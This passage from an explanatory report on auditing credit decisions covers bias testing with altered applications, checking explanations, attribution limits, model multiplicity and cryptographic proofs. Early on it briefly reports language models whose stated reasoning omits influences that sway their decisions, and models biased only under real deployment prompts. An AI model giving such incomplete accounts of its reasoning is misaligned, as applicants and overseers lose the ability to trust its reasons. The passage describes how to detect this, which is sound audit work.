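The system's sentence mentioned the missed payment and the card balance. Both lowered her score, but the college lowered it more, and it is the only item whose change would have got her the loan. A notice that repeated the sentence would have omitted a principal reason. The one-point change for the house move is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

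The same method can test for bias across many people. Researchers have sent employers matched résumés for decades, and Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than identical ones with African American names. Employers see each résumé once, but an examiner can give a language model both versions of thousands of applications in an afternoon.

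*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses altered applications to look for influences that models don't mention in their reasoning. It covers hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. It reports an influence only if the reasoning largely leaves it out and the difference in decisions passes a strict statistical test. Suppose an examiner runs 1,000 applications twice, changing only the college listed. The system accepts 60 people only with the first college and 30 only with the second, and makes the same decision both times for everyone else. If the college made no difference, those 90 people should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 such tests.

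That is convincing if the examiner tested nothing else, but someone who tests 50 characteristics will find a few odd splits by chance. A standard correction, which the study also uses, divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to one in 1,000. The result does not meet this stricter threshold, so the examiner should repeat the test on more applications before accusing anyone.

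Testing with altered applications has limits too. The tester has to think of the right item to change, and changing one item at a time can miss the combined effect of several. The test must also use the lender's full, real instructions, because Karvonen and Marks found that models that seemed fair in a bare test became biased once the company's own details were added.

A lender can avoid most of these difficulties by using the language model only to fill in a form from the applicant's bank statements. The form records, for example, whether she missed a payment and her card balance as a share of the limit. A scorecard then converts the entries into a score. The model can still misread a statement, but the applicant can check each entry against her own records, and the reasons for her score are in the scorecard.

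## Checking that a disclosed explanation is true

Anyone can check the reasons for a scorecard's result by adding up the points. An inspector checking a more complicated model usually has only a letter, a list of contributions and the company's assurance that both are right. That assurance is not enough. The bureau in CK's case showed her a very good score, which was inconsistent with her refusal.

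Suppose the invented lender sends its refused applicant this explanation: "You scored 550, which is 150 points less than an applicant with no problems. You lost 70 points for your missed payment, 70 for your high card balance and 10 for your house move." The table lists the checks an inspector can make. They should be done in order, because testing the reasons for a score is pointless if the model did not produce it.

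| Check | Access needed | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the explained model made the decision | The model and records of past decisions | Another model used for very few people |
| 2. Recompute the score | The model and the person's records | False records, or wrong reasons for a correct score |
| 3. Change the inputs and rerun | Outputs only, if the inspector can submit altered applications | Combinations that nobody tried |
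| 4. Repeat with another baseline and another method | The model and a sample of applicants' data | Errors that all the methods share |
| 5. Compare explanations for similar people | Outputs only | Most errors, if few similar people have applied |
| 6. Retrain the model | The training data and code as well | Which of several equally good models is right |

### Confirming the model and the score

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) warn in *ExpProof* that a company that keeps its model secret can use one model for decisions and explain another, or change its model after an inspection. To check for this, the inspector can draw 500 past decisions at random, run the lender's working copy on the recorded data and compare the scores. If the lender had used another model to give 1 per cent of applicants different scores, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or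 about 0.7 per cent. If it had done so for only one applicant in 1,000, the chance would be 61 per cent, so the inspector should always include the disputed decision. Because the lender may also have altered its records, the inspector should compare some of them with copies that the lender does not control, such as letters that applicants kept.

The second check is to recompute the applicant's score: 700 − 40 − 40 − 10 − 60 = 550, so the letter passes. If the lender had given a simplified formula without the 60-point penalty for having both problems, the result would have been 610, and the inspector would have known something was missing.

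The check should start from the credit file and the application form rather than the yes/no inputs the lender prepared from them, because the lender may have made a mistake in preparing those inputs. Even a correct total doesn't show whether the stated reasons are true, since the letter could have attributed 140 of the 150 points to the house move and the score would still have been 550.

### Changing the inputs

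The third check is to change each input and run the model again. Without the missed payment, the applicant scores 650, a gain of 100 points, not the 70 stated in the letter. Without the high balance, she also gains 100, which again differs from the letter's figure. Without the house move, she gains 10, as stated.

The lender could reply that its figures are correct Shapley values, which split the joint penalty equally, and that it never said removing the missed payment would add 70 points. But most people would read "cost you 70 points" that way. Suppose the cut-off is 630 and the missed payment was recorded by mistake. An applicant who read the explanation that way would expect a correction to raise her score only to 620, so she might not bother, even though correcting the record would get her the loan. The lender should instead write, "Without the missed payment you would have scored 650."

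The inspector should also change inputs that the letter does not mention, because otherwise the check cannot reveal a reason the lender left out. With 30 yes/no inputs, changing each one alone and then each pair together takes 465 runs. The lender can keep the model on its own computers while the inspector submits these altered applications, if the first check has shown which model is producing the results.

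### What attributions cannot reveal

It would be convenient to skip these runs and read the answer from the attributions that SHAP or a similar method produces. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can fail badly. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- *Complete.* The method has local accuracy, so the contributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the baseline's average.
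- *Linear.* If the model only adds up separate effects of single inputs, each input gets the contribution it would get if its own effect were the whole model.

SHAP has both. To state the theorem, choose a person, one input, a range around the person's value for that input, and a baseline. Then choose two ways in which the score might respond as the input varies within the range and the person's other data stay the same. It might rise in one and fall in the other, for example. The theorem has two conditions:

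1. The input can take every value in an interval wider than the range, and the baseline has a positive probability of values that are inside the interval but outside the range.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two responses, it includes every model that follows the response within the range, whatever the other inputs are, and that is continuous and made of two linear pieces outside it.

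Then any test that uses only the attributions to decide which response the model follows satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the chance that the test correctly accepts the first response when the model follows it. Sensitivity is the chance that it correctly chooses the second when the model follows that one. Both refer to the model on which the test does worst. No such test can guarantee that the two add up to more than 1, which is what tossing a coin gives (0.5 + 0.5).

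A model with income as its only input shows why. An applicant earns $30,000 and scores 600, and the average score is 650. Contributions must add up to the difference between her score and the average, so income gets −50. It gets −50 whether the score rises or falls between $25,000 and $35,000, as long as the average stays at 650. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the −50 whether a raise would help her.

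The theorem does not apply to the invented lender, whose yes/no inputs have no range of values, or to models that are known to be plain weighted sums. It is also about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. They checked whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if small changes to the input affected the output at all. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and other simple methods sometimes did much better on data in tables, but not reliably.

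Their remedy is to run the model many times, as in the third check. They give a formula for the chance of noticing that an input matters after n runs:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is how far the inspector changes the input, ε is the smallest effect worth noticing, and L is the maximum rate at which the model's output can change. With δ = 5 per cent, ε = 1 per cent and L = 1, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. Checking ten inputs that may act together takes about 20,000 runs, which is practical for most scoring models but not for an applicant who has to request each run by letter.

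In a November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues reach a similar result for decision trees and suggest a way to make attributions more useful. If a tree can have any number of levels, its SHAP values for one applicant rule out nothing about how it treats any finite sample of other people, but they do rule out some possibilities if the recipient knows a limit on the number of levels. A tree with three levels of questions, for example, can produce at most eight different scores, which limits how unexpectedly it can score other people. An inspector who receives SHAP values should therefore ask how many levels the trees have, which a lender can answer with a single number that reveals almost nothing about its formula.

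### When methods disagree

In the fourth check, the inspector repeats the explanation with another baseline and another method. For the refused applicant, the sizes of the two main contributions depend on the baseline, and LIME can give 88, 88 and 10 instead of 70, 70 and 10. But the missed payment always comes first or ties for first, and the house move always comes last. The inspector can therefore accept the letter's ordering of these two and treat the exact figures with caution.

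Some differences are only noise, because the software usually works with random samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) first measures this noise by comparing a method with itself, using different random starting points. If the contribution of a card balance moves by as much as six points when only the starting point changes, a five-point gap between the lender's figure and the inspector's is not evidence of a real difference.

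Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed six measures of how closely two explanations agree. Suppose one method gives an applicant's four largest contributions as late payments −60, card use −40, account age −20 and enquiries −15. A second method gives late payments −55, account age +30, card use −25 and a new loan −20.

| Measure | What it measures | Result here |
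|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top four found in both lists | 3 of 4 |
| Rank agreement | Share found in both lists at the same position | 1 of 4 |
| Sign agreement | Share found in both lists with the same direction | 2 of 4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 1 of 4 |
| Rank correlation | Match in the order of chosen inputs, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
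| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen inputs in the same order | 2 of 3 |

(The last two rows use the three inputs that both lists contain.) Krishna and colleagues developed the measures from interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Disagreement was stronger on German loan records with 20 inputs than on COMPAS records with seven, and it tended to be at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression.

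They also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. Many chose an explanation because its method had the better theory or the more recent paper, or because it matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met conflicting explanations in their own work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring which explanation matched the model more closely. The sample is tiny, but an inspector should still ask how a company chose its explanation method.

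Recent results on credit data suggest that explanation methods agree better on which inputs matter than on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs across all applicants, but the correlation between their rankings was too weak to rule out chance. LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. Disagreement over order is awkward for American lenders, who must list the key factors behind a credit score in order of importance.

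*XALIGN* (2026) found that several explanation methods agreed about the German loan records, for instance on the length and amount of the loan. It treats this as a sign that the pattern does not come from one particular technique, but not as proof that the pattern is correct or causal. That seems right for models trained only to predict well. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree. For such models, agreement would be much weaker evidence, because the developer would have trained for it.

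### Comparing similar applicants

The fifth check requires only decisions and letters, which a consumer group could collect. It can quickly expose a false general statement. If the invented lender writes, "We refuse everyone who has missed a payment," one accepted applicant with a missed payment and a score of 660 would disprove this.

Confirming an explanation in this way is much harder. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied explanations meant to hold for people similar to the applicant, such as those from LIME and Anchors. They proved that the number of cases an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population each explanation covers. If an explanation covers one applicant in 1,000, a collection of 10,000 letters will include letters to about ten people on whom it can be tested. If it covers one in a million,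 there will probably be nobody to test it on.

The share of people an explanation covers can be very small. In an artificial example, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that a weighted sum either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. They conclude that applicants who pool their letters can never guarantee that the explanations are true, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Their proof does not cover SHAP, but Günther and colleagues show that collecting more SHAP explanations does not help either if the model can be arbitrarily complex.

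*XAudit* (2022) gives more reason for optimism about auditors who can also query the model. In its experiments, explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries auditors needed, though the worst cases remained bad. It leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future research, so an inspector should rely on this reduction only after the explanations have passed the third check.

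### Explanations from an interested party

A developer looking for a fault in a model wants an accurate explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant cannot use against it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this conflict of interest makes the bank's explanations of little use to the applicant. According to the paper, complicated models have no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose among many plausible explanations without breaking any technical rule. It can pick the explanation method, its settings, the baseline and even the model.

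Their examples show how much freedom this gives. With a common type of model trained on the German loan records, each person had more than 100 counterfactuals. In an artificial example with two groups of people, taking the baseline from one group instead of everyone moved almost all of the contribution from one input to the other. On medical data, the SHAP explanations of a model that was right 96 per cent of the time were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. A company can even manipulate attributions to hide an input its model relies on.

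American notices are partly meant to discourage discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the notices would no longer do so if a lender could disclose an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

Bordt and colleagues therefore advise an examiner who can run the model to ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but an inspector deciding whether a letter broke the law can't ignore the letter. Bordt and colleagues also go too far in claiming that no explanation is correct. There is no correct way to split 60 joint points between two inputs, but "Without the missed payment you would have scored 650" is either true or false of a given model. Regulators can reduce the company's freedom to choose its explanation by requiring statements of that kind, and by fixing the method and baseline in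 advance where they still want contributions.

Later work has taken the argument in two directions. Günther and colleagues, including two researchers behind the 2022 paper, point out that their results hold even when the company is honest, so good intentions would not solve the problem. Yadav and colleagues accept that companies have a reason to cheat and use cryptography to try to make one kind of cheating impossible.

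### Equally good models, different reasons

An explanation can pass all five checks and still reflect an accident of training. Suppose that in a lender's past records, all the borrowers who missed a card payment, and only those borrowers, also paid a late fee. One training run produces a model that subtracts 100 points for the missed payment. Another run, with a different random start, produces a model that subtracts 100 points for the fee instead. The two models agree on every past borrower's score. If the lender refuses a new applicant with both marks, the reason it gives her will be the missed payment under the first model and the fee under the second. If she had instead paid on time and the bank had charged the fee by mistake, the lender would accept her under the first model and refuse her under the second.

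Researchers call a set of models with similar accuracy a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models of a given type whose error exceeds that of a satisfactory reference model by no more than a small tolerance. If the reference model is wrong for 20 per cent of people and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model of that type with an error of up to 21 per cent belongs to the set.

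*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured the effect on decisions using COMPAS records. A model 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for more than 17 per cent of people. Models can also reach the same decision for different reasons. Bordt and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees on the German loan records, then generated counterfactuals for a typical person from the trees. Fewer than half of these counterfactuals also worked for the logistic regression, so a person who followed the advice from the trees would often have failed under the other model.

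*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models from a 2020 study. Gender influenced one model, while the other relied on inputs such as income and tax history. The models made identical predictions for everyone in the data, so comparing their decisions could not have revealed this difference.

Such conflicts are unavoidable when inputs are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the late-fee example, a faithful ranking puts the missed payment first for one model and the fee first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete one has to put one of the two inputs first. One option is to give up completeness and report a tie. For an applicant, "missed payment or late fee, which we cannot separate"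 would be more informative than either reason alone.

An inspector with the training data and code can look for such accidents by retraining the model. Suppose that 48 of 50 new versions refuse the applicant, 30 mainly because of the missed payment and 18 mainly because of the fee. The stated reason then depends on chance much more than the refusal does. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that different attributions do not prove that two models work differently, so the inspector should also change the inputs in each version and compare the scores.

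A letter that names the fee is still true if the model that made the decision used the fee, and both US and EU law require that model's reasons. But a bank may find it harder to justify a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, as *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) notes. Such models disagree most often near the cut-off, and their disagreements disproportionately affect minority groups, according to research cited in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), which proposes corrections that reduce disagreement but slightly lower accuracy. A lender could also average the scores of many models, which would make both the decision and the reasons depend less on one random start.

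### Checking a model that stays secret

None of these checks requires the company to publish its model. A court or authority can receive the model under seal and appoint an independent expert to run the checks and report only the results. For the invented lender, the expert could report that the applicant's score is 550 points and would be 650 without the missed payment. This would give her the information she needs while revealing very little to the lender's competitors.

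But the applicant has to trust the expert and can't repeat the work. She can at least propose tests, such as rerunning the model with her corrected card limit, and the expert can publish the code for the tests without publishing the model. Expert time is expensive, so expert review suits disputes and regular inspections better than checking millions of refusal letters.

Cryptography can replace some of that trust. In a 2017 law review article, Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed two tools for holding automated decisions to account. With the first, called a commitment, the company publishes a short code computed from its model before making any decisions. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the company can't later produce a different model that matches the code. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the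 secret numbers in it.

*ExpProof* applies both tools to LIME. The bank commits to its model's weights and sends each applicant a decision, an explanation and a proof that the explanation was produced from the committed model by the agreed method. To stop the bank from choosing LIME's random variations to suit itself, the bank and the applicant each supply a random number, and neither can control the result.

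Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, two of them about credit. For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The proof took up about 13 kilobytes. A variant of LIME that first locates the boundary between approval and refusal needed almost five minutes per proof. At 1.5 minutes each, a lender with 1,000 refusals a day would need 25 hours to produce the proofs one after another on such a server.

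The models were also tiny, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the forests. A lender's model may have hundreds of trees. A valid proof guarantees only that the company ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The applicant's data could still be wrong, the LIME explanation could match the model poorly, and the company could have designed the model to mislead. Proving how a company trained its model requires a separate, more demanding proof.

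A regulator can use commitments without waiting for faster proofs. It can require lenders to deposit a new, dated code whenever they change a model, and to keep the model itself. An inspector who receives the model two years later can recompute the code in seconds and check whether it is the version the lender was using on 3 March.
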